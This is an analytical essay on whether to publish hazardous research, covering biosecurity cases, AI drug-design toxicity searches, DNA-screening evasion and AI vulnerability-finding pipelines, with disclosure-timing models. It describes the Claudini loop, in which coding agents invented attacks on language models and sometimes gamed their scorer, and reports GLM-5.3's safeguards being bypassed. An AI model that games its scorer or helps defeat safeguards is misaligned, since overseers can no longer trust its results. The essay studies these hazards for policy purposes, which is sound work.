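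Keim praised the journal for warning the public without printing the dangerous detail, but he thought Arnon's team could have given other laboratories the bacterium sooner and the sequence in confidence. Other scientists had to work out the sequence from scratch. He suggested that a neutral third party could keep such data, or that the secrecy could expire after a fixed period, to stop researchers from using secrecy to hold back their competitors.

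Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, see this case as one in which excessive caution made the risk harder to assess. Botulinum researchers were told of a hazard with no existing remedy but had nothing to test the claim with. The maintainers of curl, by contrast, were able to reject most of the "confirmed" vulnerabilities that AI pipelines sent them because they had the reports and the reproducers.

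### Lists of dangerous viruses

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned about programmes that collect viruses from wild animals and try to work out which could cause a pandemic. Scientists have already published the genomes of many animal viruses, most of which are harmless to people. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2022, Esvelt argued that our ignorance of which ones are dangerous protects us, because an attacker with thousands of genomes does not know which one to make. A credible programme that singled out the worst few would remove that protection. Thousands of people already have the training to produce some viruses from a published genome, so Esvelt compared identifying a pandemic virus to spreading nuclear weapons.

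In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard. The dangerous part of the output may be a single line that ranks one virus above the rest. Withholding the genomes would do little if they are already public. To reduce the hazard, a programme would have to withhold the ranking or not produce it.

That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of such programmes, because health agencies want the ranking to know which viruses to watch. Matthew Aliota, a virologist at the University of Minnesota, told Undark that scientists can either wait for more dangerous viruses to become common or identify the relevant mutations in advance and look for them. Esvelt replies that a company cannot find out whether a vaccine protects people from a virus that no one is catching, so early identification helps vaccine development less than it seems to.

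Whether anyone can rank viruses well matters to both sides. SpillOver is an open-source tool that scores animal viruses on 31 risk factors to estimate how likely each is to spread to people. Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, noticed that eight of those factors use knowledge that scientists gain only after a virus has infected people. When they removed those eight, the probability that the tool scored a randomly chosen human virus above a randomly chosen non-human one fell from 0.94 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

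A score of 0.73 is much better than chance but not good enough to pick out one pandemic virus from thousands. This weakens both the case for public health benefits and, for now, Esvelt's case for danger, since an attacker who trusted the top of the list would probably choose badly. A ranking backed by laboratory tests would be more useful to vaccine developers but also more dangerous to publish. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* also warns that large-scale efforts to collect viruses and characterise them in laboratories risk accidents as well as dual-use findings.

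The US government stopped one such programme early. DEEP VZN, run by the country's foreign aid agency, was to spend $125 million over five years training people in 12 countries to find and study animal viruses. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that it ended before field work began, after receiving about a tenth of its money. BMJ Group (2023) found the decision in a Senate committee document that July. The cancellation stopped the training and surveillance along with any ranking the programme might have produced. Restricting publication of the results instead might have preserved some of the benefit, but only if the agency could have kept a list secret across 12 countries.

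### 40,000 toxic molecules

In the cases so far, people did the searching, but AI makes the search much easier. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company. The company used an AI pipeline to propose molecules that might become medicines, and normally counted predicted toxicity against a candidate. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, organised by a Swiss government laboratory, its researchers set the pipeline to seek toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known, several other chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

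The team published the warning, the main numbers and a general account of what it had done, but not the molecules. The company had built the pipeline partly from open-source tools and public data, but it was commercial software, so the company had no plan to give it away anyway. In the categories used earlier, the team published the idea and withheld both the pipeline and the artifacts.

The alarming count of 40,000 comes from a scorer, and nobody checked it. The team never made any of the new molecules, and rightly so, since that would have meant making suspected chemical weapons. The known agents on the list show that the pipeline could find real poisons, but they don't show what share of the other candidates would be toxic, stable or possible to make.

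The pipeline matters more than the molecules. Deleting a list that took six hours to generate protects little, because anyone who has the pipeline can generate another in an afternoon. The researchers acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They suggested that developers of such models consider offering access through a monitored online service, which would let the developers see who was using a model and cut off misuse.

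The warning has since become a standard example in debates about AI and weapons, as the team wanted. But a very large audience also learned from it that software could search for toxic molecules. Lewis and colleagues had described this trade-off four years earlier, noting that bad actors can learn from public concern about a hazard which approaches experts fear. American concern about bioterrorism, for instance, helped prompt al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Still, chemists who could have acted on the warning probably did not need it, since searching for toxicity is an obvious idea to anyone whose job involves avoiding it, and people who regulate chemicals or sell drug-design software had more to learn from it.

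### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

Unlike the earlier teams, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested a product that somebody could fix. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. The software largely relies on similarity to known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, the team tested whether the software would still recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned.

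The team, led from Microsoft, used openly available design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them past four screening tools, which missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and never made the proteins. Before publishing, the researchers told the makers of the screening tools and other biosecurity experts in confidence and worked with them on patches, as a software team would with a serious flaw. After the update, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to still work.

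The published paper explains the weakness, the tests and the improvement. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which holds them under tiered access. The material is sorted by hazard, from low-risk summaries to technical data to the software pipelines, which are in the highest tier. Researchers who want restricted material apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Those it approves sign an agreement suited to what they receive. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

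Science accepted this arrangement in place of the open data it normally expects. It is close to what the biosecurity board asked for in 2012 and could not get, and it includes the neutral third party that Keim proposed after the botulinum case. It helped that Wittmann's team had about two years to prepare and did not have to negotiate with journals in public. The team also treated the pipeline as more sensitive than any one protein it produced. That makes sense here because patched software will catch most of the existing variants, but someone with the pipeline could generate new ones and look for those the software still misses.

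The patches have clear limits. About 3% of the most worrying variants still got through, only orders placed with companies that use the updated software are protected, and better design tools may produce variants that the patches miss. The variants "most likely to work" were also picked out by computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the 3% would be dangerous. Tiered access is little more than a year old, so there has been little time to test it. A fair test would be whether laboratories that compete with the original team, or doubt its findings, can get the data within weeks.

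### Where the comparison with software fails

A pathogen's closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine or an antitoxin, which may take years to develop, protect some people poorly and never reach others. The biosecurity board nevertheless applied the logic of coordinated disclosure in its November 2012 report, which listed missing or inadequate countermeasures as one of four grounds for restricting a flu paper. The others were a more dangerous virus, a near-term risk, and information that people with ordinary skills and equipment could misuse without learning much more. The board added that it might be right to delay a paper until countermeasures were widely available. A paper on a pandemic flu virus could then be delayed indefinitely.

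Biology looks safer than software on the fourth ground, because turning a sequence or a molecule on a screen into a weapon takes laboratory skill, much of which is hard to write down. This protects against amateurs much more than against governments. Lewis and colleagues argue that the choice to publish should take into account which of these a publisher is worried about. If the plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, they can probably rediscover an easy finding, so publishing it adds little risk and helps everyone else. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy finding may give them a step they could not manage alone. Metasploit's critics had the second group in mind, and so did the virologist who thought many laboratories could use Fouchier's answer.

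Lewis and colleagues suggest that the most hazardous information is whatever is hardest for an attacker to get, which may be a widely useful technique or practical know-how rather than an experimental result. In 2012 the hardest thing to get was the set of mutations. Urbina's team generated candidates easily, and the hard part for an attacker would have been making and testing them. As AI makes searching easier, withholding a list of candidates protects less, and publishing instructions that replace laboratory skill becomes more dangerous.

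A well-meaning laboratory that repeats a published experiment on a dangerous virus could also start an outbreak by accident. Software has no real counterpart to this hazard, since a maintainer who runs a published fuzzer on their own code risks little more than wasted time. Vetting users for malice does not prevent such accidents. Osterholm's worry about careless laboratories would therefore apply to tiered access too, unless the people granting access also checked how safely each applicant worked.

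The fix in the Wittmann case worked because it changed software. The proteins are as dangerous as before, but the DNA for them is harder to order. A similar fix may be possible wherever a design has to go through a supplier before it becomes a physical object. There is no equivalent checkpoint for the H5N1 samples that laboratories already hold, and the virus can also change in a cow or a duck, where no supplier is involved.

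## Could others rebuild a withheld pipeline?

Withholding a pipeline protects people only until somebody else builds one as good, and some security writers think this has already happened. In June, Uren (2026) called the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had caught up. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, published the same month, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, similarly argued that keeping a reported flaw confidential matters much less now that attackers can find it with their own models.

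How far they are right depends on which part of a pipeline is hard to replace: the model, the harness, the seed library or the scorer.

### A pipeline made of public parts

Almost everything in the *Claudini* loop was available to anyone. In most runs, *Claudini* used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.6 and a prompt asking for a better way to attack language models. The agent started with a library of 33 published attack methods and their results. It read the earlier results, wrote a new method, submitted it for scoring and started again. The scorer ran each new method with a fixed amount of computation and measured its error (lower is better). The agent's best method had a much lower error than any published method, even after a conventional optimisation program had tuned each of the best 25 published methods over 100 trials.

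To see how much the library of 33 methods contributed, the team repeated the search with only one of them. Opus 4.6's best error rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12, which was worse than the 1.70 the conventional program had reached just by tuning a published method. The error for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rose, from 1.06 to 6.03.

The library clearly mattered, but it is harder to call it scarce, since every method in it was already public. The agents in the one-method runs also had internet access, although nobody told them to look for earlier work. Opus found and used another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one it had. The agents in these runs lacked a collection of methods that someone had already got working and tested in the same way. The work of building one would stop many amateurs but probably not a specialist, and an agent with the right instructions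 could do much of it.

The model was replaceable too, though not by every model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on targets neither had seen during the search, with errors of 0.24 and 0.26. The two agents also arrived at the same idea. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did worse than the conventional tuning program.

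Kimi and Opus started from the same library, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated teams would be. In another *Claudini* experiment, two separate Opus runs with the same library produced very different methods, which succeeded on 75% and 80% of the test cases. A rival who rebuilds a pipeline may therefore match its performance without finding the same attacks.

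*Claudini* argues that publishing its attacks helps people build defences. The weaknesses exist anyway, it says, and "keeping them quiet only helps the attackers who would find them anyway." Its results partly support this. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and a downloadable model did this as well as a closed one, so a capable attacker could probably have found the attacks without the paper.

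But the argument covers only attackers who would have done the search. The one-method runs suggest that many would fall well short unless they first assembled a good library. Publication saves time for people who could have run the search, and it also helps those who never could, the group that worried Metasploit's critics. The team's claim that misuse would be limited is better supported, because its attacks require access to the inner workings of the target model, which outsiders generally don't have for closed models.

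The argument is stronger for the loop than for the attacks. The loop is little more than a prompt and a command to repeat it, so others could rebuild it from a description in a paper. Withholding the code while publishing that description would have protected very little.

### How much does a harness add?

Other pipelines have much more elaborate harnesses. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested how much such harnesses add by running general coding agents on the 104 practice websites that Mako's makers used. The agents could write and run code but had nothing built specifically for attacks.

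Dhakal and colleagues tested three agents running the same model, GPT-5. OpenAI's Codex did best, solving 70 sites on each of two passes. Adding security instructions to its prompt lowered its score. They then compared Codex's scores with the published scores of two purpose-built attack systems, matching the models as closely as they could.

| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Purpose-built system | Gain from the purpose-built harness |
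|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA: 76.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT V2: 85.0% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | None with this model | |

The purpose-built harnesses added between 5 and 10 percentage points, while switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 with no change to the harness. GPT-5.5 also had a higher spending limit, but this explains only a small part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 sites within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents per site.

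An attacker without the better harness can also try again. Across two passes, Codex solved 77.9% of the sites at least once with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly more than each purpose-built system's published score. With GPT-5.5 it solved 99 of the 104, at an average of $0.67 per site on each pass. Mako solved all 104 for about seven times as much per site. Its makers withheld its tools to keep such attacks laborious, but on these sites, at least, most of that labour was already unnecessary.

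These comparisons are rough because Dhakal and colleagues did not run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves and had to repair about 40 of the practice sites. The sites are also public, so newer models may have learned something about them in training, which would exaggerate the gain from a better model.

Harness design still made a large difference. With GPT-5, the other two general agents, OpenCode and Pi, solved 53% and 50% of the sites on average. Codex's lead over them was larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex, though Codex also spent more than twice as much. But Codex, the best of the three general harnesses, was already free to download.

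ChainAgent is still the main counterexample, because it did far better than Codex with the same model. It was built for one narrow job using knowledge from real attacks, whereas the practice sites mostly test well-known types of weakness that a general model's training data covers at length. A withheld harness is probably hardest to replace when it contains such specialised knowledge and is therefore partly a seed library.

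### Telling real flaws from false ones

It is now easy to generate suspected bugs, but checking them still takes a lot of work. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Valsorda thinks the bottleneck is now working out which findings are real, and that attackers probably face the same problem.

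That would make the scorer the scarce part of a flaw-finding pipeline. But an attacker can often manage with a simpler scorer than a defender needs. A maintainer has to decide whether each reported flaw matters to users, which depends on how people install and use the software. An attacker needs only one way in and can try candidates on a private copy of the target until one works. Attackers can also ignore any candidate their test leaves uncertain, while a maintainer who does that may miss a serious flaw.

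Models can game even a simple scorer. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed a shortcut in *Claudini*'s scoring task that lowered the error without producing a better attack. In one run, Opus ran out of real improvements and began using tricks such as searching for lucky random starting points. The team told GPT-5.5 not to use its shortcut, and tests on fresh targets showed that Opus's tricks did not help. Somebody who copied the loop without these precautions could get excellent scores for useless attacks. A team that wants to withhold something should therefore consider its specialised knowledge and well-tested scorer first, because rivals can download the rest or find a substitute.

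### How often do two people find the same flaw?

For an artifact, the equivalent question is whether somebody else will find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart at the research organisation RAND, estimated the chance at 5.7% a year, which supports waiting quietly for a fix. The study used a private collection of zero-day exploits covering 2002 to 2016. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that somebody else found and disclosed one of these flaws was under 1% in the first 90 days, and the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. CyberScoop reports that only 40% of the flaws became known over 14 years.

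These figures suggest that a three-month wait is very safe, but not everyone in the trade believed them. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life of a zero-day closer to one year.

A Harvard team got a higher rate the same year, first estimating in July 2017 that people rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). The team then found that some of its duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. With these removed, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the overall rate at 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws, with a range from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android phones.

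The Harvard and RAND studies were measuring different things:

- Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered only if somebody else found it and it became public. If two attackers secretly held the same flaw, it did not count. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that at least two different parties had reported.
- The RAND flaws came from one group's private stock. A group like that has good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. The Harvard flaws were in popular software that many people were searching, and somebody had already reported each of them.
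- RAND's 5.7% is a rate per year. Harvard's revised 12.7% is the share of all the flaws in its data that had a duplicate report, however long that took.

A flaw that a pipeline finds in a popular open-source program probably resembles the Harvard sample more than the RAND one. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, partly because a fix prevents later reports. But independent discoveries can also cluster for other reasons. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years until two teams found it within a few days of each other.

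### Many people running one pipeline

Both studies describe a time when people and fuzzers searched for flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test of three AI models that the security company Echo published in November 2026. Each model searched the same versions of three open-source projects with the same harness. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

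The overlap is high by the standards of 2017, although the headline makes it sound very low. The three models made 143 finds of 121 distinct flaws, counting each flaw once for every model that found it. Of those finds, 43 (30%) were of flaws that at least one other model also found. That share is more than five times RAND's yearly rate, and it comes from a single test. However, Echo checked the flaws itself, so a maintainer's review might have rejected some.

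Other figures vary widely. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports much lower agreement between commercial tools. Unchecked findings may include many false alarms, which two tools are less likely to share. In MobileCybench, by contrast, five agents exploited 19 flaws between them, and all five found four of those. About 4% of Anthropic's own findings had turned out to be duplicates by November.

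These comparisons involve different models or tools. People who run the same pipeline share its blind spots as well as its strengths, so their finds should overlap more. In the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 sites on each of two passes, and 59 of them (84%) were the same. The overlap would be lower in a large program with thousands of places to look, but it should still be higher than with different models or tools. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, already links curl's duplicate reports to people running the same tools.

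A short calculation shows how this changes the cost of publishing an artifact. Suppose each run of a public pipeline has probability *p* of finding a certain flaw, and attackers run it *n* times before the patch comes out. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Twenty runs give *r* = 0.88 for an easy flaw with *p* = 0.1, but only 0.18 for a hard one with *p* = 0.01.

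In the earlier model, publishing an unfixed artifact did expected harm *h*. If attackers would have had it anyway with probability *r*, publication adds only about (1 − *r*)*h*. At RAND's rate of 5.7% over a year, that is 0.94*h*. With 20 attackers running the same pipeline, it is 0.12*h* for the easy flaw and 0.82*h* for the hard one. (For a working exploit, *r* should be the chance that attackers would have built one themselves, not just noticed the flaw.)

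Publishing the artifact adds less harm only because the public pipeline has already exposed people to the flaw. For the university team with 20 flaws, releasing the pipeline early would remove most of the protection that comes from keeping the easy finds private, but would leave most of it for the hard ones. Valsorda's view of confidentiality is therefore about right for flaws that common tools find easily, but it goes too far for the rest.

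### How much time does withholding buy?

If a pipeline's strength comes from a closed model, outsiders can match it once an open-weight model catches up. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this takes six to seven months for security work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. In October the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate could easily be off by a month or two.

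Other estimates are somewhat shorter. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared release dates in summer 2026 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag was about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. This contradicts Uren's view that the gap had closed by June. At the end of September, however, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, about five months after Anthropic announced it. The researchers also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

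The lag also depends on the task. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 was well behind, with 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Withholding a closed model may therefore hardly delay someone who only wants a list of flaws, but it may delay someone who needs working exploits considerably more.

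Withholding a harness seems to delay rivals less than withholding a model. GPT-5.5 came out about eight months after GPT-5, and plain Codex scored 25 points higher with it, a gain of roughly three points a month. At that pace, better models make up for the lack of a harness worth 5 to 10 points in two or three months. Based on Epoch's estimate, a team that withholds both a closed model and a harness of this kind might delay its rivals by eight to ten months, if they don't build a good harness of their own. Withholding the harness of a specialised system such as ChainAgent might delay them considerably longer, but nobody has measured that.

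Whether six or seven months is long enough depends on the software. curl took 29 days to fix its serious September flaw, and organisations in Kenna Security's data took an average of 53 days to install a fix released before any exploit. That adds up to 82 days and leaves about half of the window for finding the flaws. But if the maker uses the full 90 days and a large organisation then needs six months to reach 90% of its machines, the flaw stays open on some machines for at least nine months, longer than the window. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November had no known patch. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes an official warning that attackers have the most success with flaws in the first two years after disclosure.

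The period after a fix becomes public has also become more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Even if a team keeps its exploit secret while people update, an attacker may be able to build one from the public fix quite cheaply.

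The window may also get shorter. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the closed leaders on general benchmarks on 3 December. If the lag in security work fell to the same level, curl's 29 days and the average organisation's 53 would leave defenders only 11 days to find the flaws.

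## Does a public pipeline help defenders more than attackers?

Defenders can run a public pipeline too, so publishing one could in principle leave people safer overall. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for judging whether it would. They ask only whether a publication prevents more misuse than it causes, leaving out other benefits such as scientific progress, so a publication could fail their test and still be worth making.

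### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would have had without publication, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from each other. For an artifact, this depends mostly on how hard the flaw is to find. For a pipeline, it depends on which parts are hard to rebuild. *Claudini*'s loop was easy to copy, while ChainAgent's specialised knowledge would take more work to reproduce. Sharing makes both pipelines easier to get, since one group that can rebuild a pipeline can pass it to many others that can't.

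Researchers often add that if they don't publish, another team soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This matters a lot for pipelines because so many teams are building similar ones. Each could truthfully say that its own release changes little, even if together they released everything. However, the rule suits a conference or a funder better than a single team, whose restraint achieves little if no other team holds back.

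Attackers also have to be able to use what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A working exploit takes so little skill to use that even script kiddies benefit. Using a pipeline is harder, because attackers must install the harness, pay for a model and deal with its refusals. Publishing code mostly helps less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper, while a new idea is most useful to experts who had nearly found it themselves.

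### What defenders gain

The same questions apply to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: how many extra people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

The details of an attack are most useful to the maker of the flawed product, who can get nearly all of that benefit from a private report. Publishing them mainly helps others, such as users who can switch off a feature until they have the patch. Private reports are a poorer substitute for publishing a pipeline, because a team can report only the flaws it found. Maintainers of software it never tested gain nothing unless they can run the pipeline themselves. That takes time and money, and many open-source maintainers have little of either.

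Automatic updates can spread the fix for a software flaw, but no such fix exists for a pipeline itself. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an older case that falls in between. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The method worked on many buildings, much as an attack algorithm works on many targets, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

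### Norms borrowed from computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly in response to a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared misuse, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, and one of two students who replicated the model argued that OpenAI's delay of several months was far longer than the month or so common when disclosing software flaws.

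Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying disclosure norms from software security to AI research. They argue that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders because makers can fix a flaw completely within weeks and distribute the patch easily. AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than disclosing software flaws.

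A pipeline that finds software flaws falls partly on each side of this comparison. The flaws it finds are ordinary ones, and the usual disclosure norms suit them fairly well. The pipeline itself is AI research that nobody can patch, so the warning applies to it even if every flaw it finds can be fixed. The software side of the comparison also looks weaker than it did in 2020, because Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported by November 2026.

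### What a deadline does

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives the standard economic argument for a disclosure deadline. In its model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software maker, knowing this, decides when to release a patch. The best deadline falls between two extremes. If the period is too short, attackers learn of the flaw while users have no protection. If it is too long, the maker can put off the work, since it pays for the patch while its users suffer much of the harm from delay.

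*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before somebody else finds it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three harder to meet. People using common tools find the same easy flaws, and GLM-5.3 has turned Mozilla's published fixes into working exploits.

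A release date for a pipeline can also put pressure on software makers, if they know about the pipeline and can use it. Browser makers had no deadline for dealing with the fuzzer ref_fuzz and took two years, the sort of delay that Arora and colleagues' model predicts.

### A race between a patch and an exploit

Landolt and colleagues study a timing decision made by the company that builds an AI model, rather than by whoever finds a flaw. The company chooses a window, the number of weeks defenders have the new model before attackers get it. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The company can also withhold the model from both sides.

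The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker has to find it and write an exploit. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. A working exploit does harm every week, but less as more users install the patch. Full installation takes about nine weeks in the game, based on an industry average of 63 days, and a better AI model does not shorten it.

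Suppose both sides have already found the flaw, the defender has written a patch, and both are using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Over one week, the attacker has a 26% chance of finishing the exploit, and the defender has a 37% chance of finishing the tests. The chance that only the defender succeeds is 0.37 × 0.74, or about 27%, and the chance that only the attacker succeeds is 0.26 × 0.63, or about 16%. There is a 10% chance that both succeed and a 47% chance that neither does. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, its chance of finishing drops to 14%, and the chance that it alone succeeds drops to 9%.

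The defender is ahead in that week but has more steps to complete. A step with a weekly success chance of *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the exploit therefore takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The patch takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks, where the final 1 is the week for shipping. The same sum for each release policy gives:

| Release policy | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who is first |
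|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets Mythos Preview, and both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides get Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender gets Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Suppose one week of attacks while no users have the patch does one unit of harm. With times rounded to whole weeks, a public release leads to about 7 units of harm, because the attacker has three weeks before the patch ships and then keeps attacking users who have not installed it. If only the defender has the new model, the attacks start after about a third of users have the patch, and the total harm is about 2.4 units.

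These calculations leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a published patch, which the full game includes. Landolt and colleagues find that when both sides move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview at the same time, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's result barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero would mean no harm or cost. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first improves its result by 3.48 compared with public release, and attack frequency falls back to 0.27. The defender's result therefore depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and very little on the level they share.

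However, Landolt and colleagues estimated these success rates rather than measuring them. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, gave each persona benchmark results and the models' documentation, and averaged the estimates. When they varied the rates within the spread of the five personas' answers, a period of early access was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs. But personas of the same model may well share the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

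The rates also matter more than Landolt and colleagues suggest when they attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. With their rates for GPT-4o, the patch takes about 35 weeks and the exploit about 39, so the defender finishes first despite having more steps. The attacker moves ahead only with the newer models, because the panel thought that exploit writing had improved faster than patching. If the panel was wrong about that, a public release would look much better for defenders.

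The recommended window is even less certain. For Mythos Preview it is 24 weeks, or about five and a half months. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs an AI company, so they picked a cost from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. The finding that a moderate delay is best follows partly from this choice, though the finding about the gap does not. The 24-week window is also only slightly shorter than the six to seven months that open-weight models currently take to catch up on security work.

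### From models to pipelines

Landolt and colleagues wrote about releasing AI models, so applying their game to pipelines extends their work. The main difference is that a better model helps with every step of the race, while a pipeline may help with only one or two.

Suppose both sides have Mythos Preview, and a public pipeline doubles each side's weekly chance of finding a flaw, a figure invented for illustration. Both save about 1.6 weeks, so the attacker still leads by 3.1 weeks. If the pipeline also doubles the chance of writing a working exploit, the lead grows to 5 weeks. If it instead doubles the chances of writing and testing a patch, the lead nearly disappears. This is consistent with Landolt and colleagues' sensitivity tests, in which the defender's rates for writing and testing patches had the most influence on harm.

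An agent that breaks into running systems speeds up the attacker's steps but not the defender's slowest ones. This helps explain why Happe and colleagues expect autonomous attack agents to favour attackers in the short term, even if such agents eventually give more people access to security testing.

The game also has no good equivalent of a team that withholds its pipeline but uses it to report flaws. In the game, defenders gain nothing from a new model that nobody receives. But a team with a private pipeline can find flaws for many defenders, who then need only write, test and ship the patches. Withholding the pipeline gives defenders an advantage over attackers on those flaws, though only on as many as the team has time to report.

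### DARPA's open-source pipelines

The best real-world test of publishing pipelines that also write patches is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours with no human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them.

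DARPA wanted defenders to have the systems, and it later confirmed that all seven finalists' systems became open source. But by March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had found, in *OSS-CRS*, that all seven were "largely unusable outside their original teams" because each depended on competition infrastructure that no longer existed. They aim to fix this with their own project, which OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, says it now hosts along with one finalist's system.

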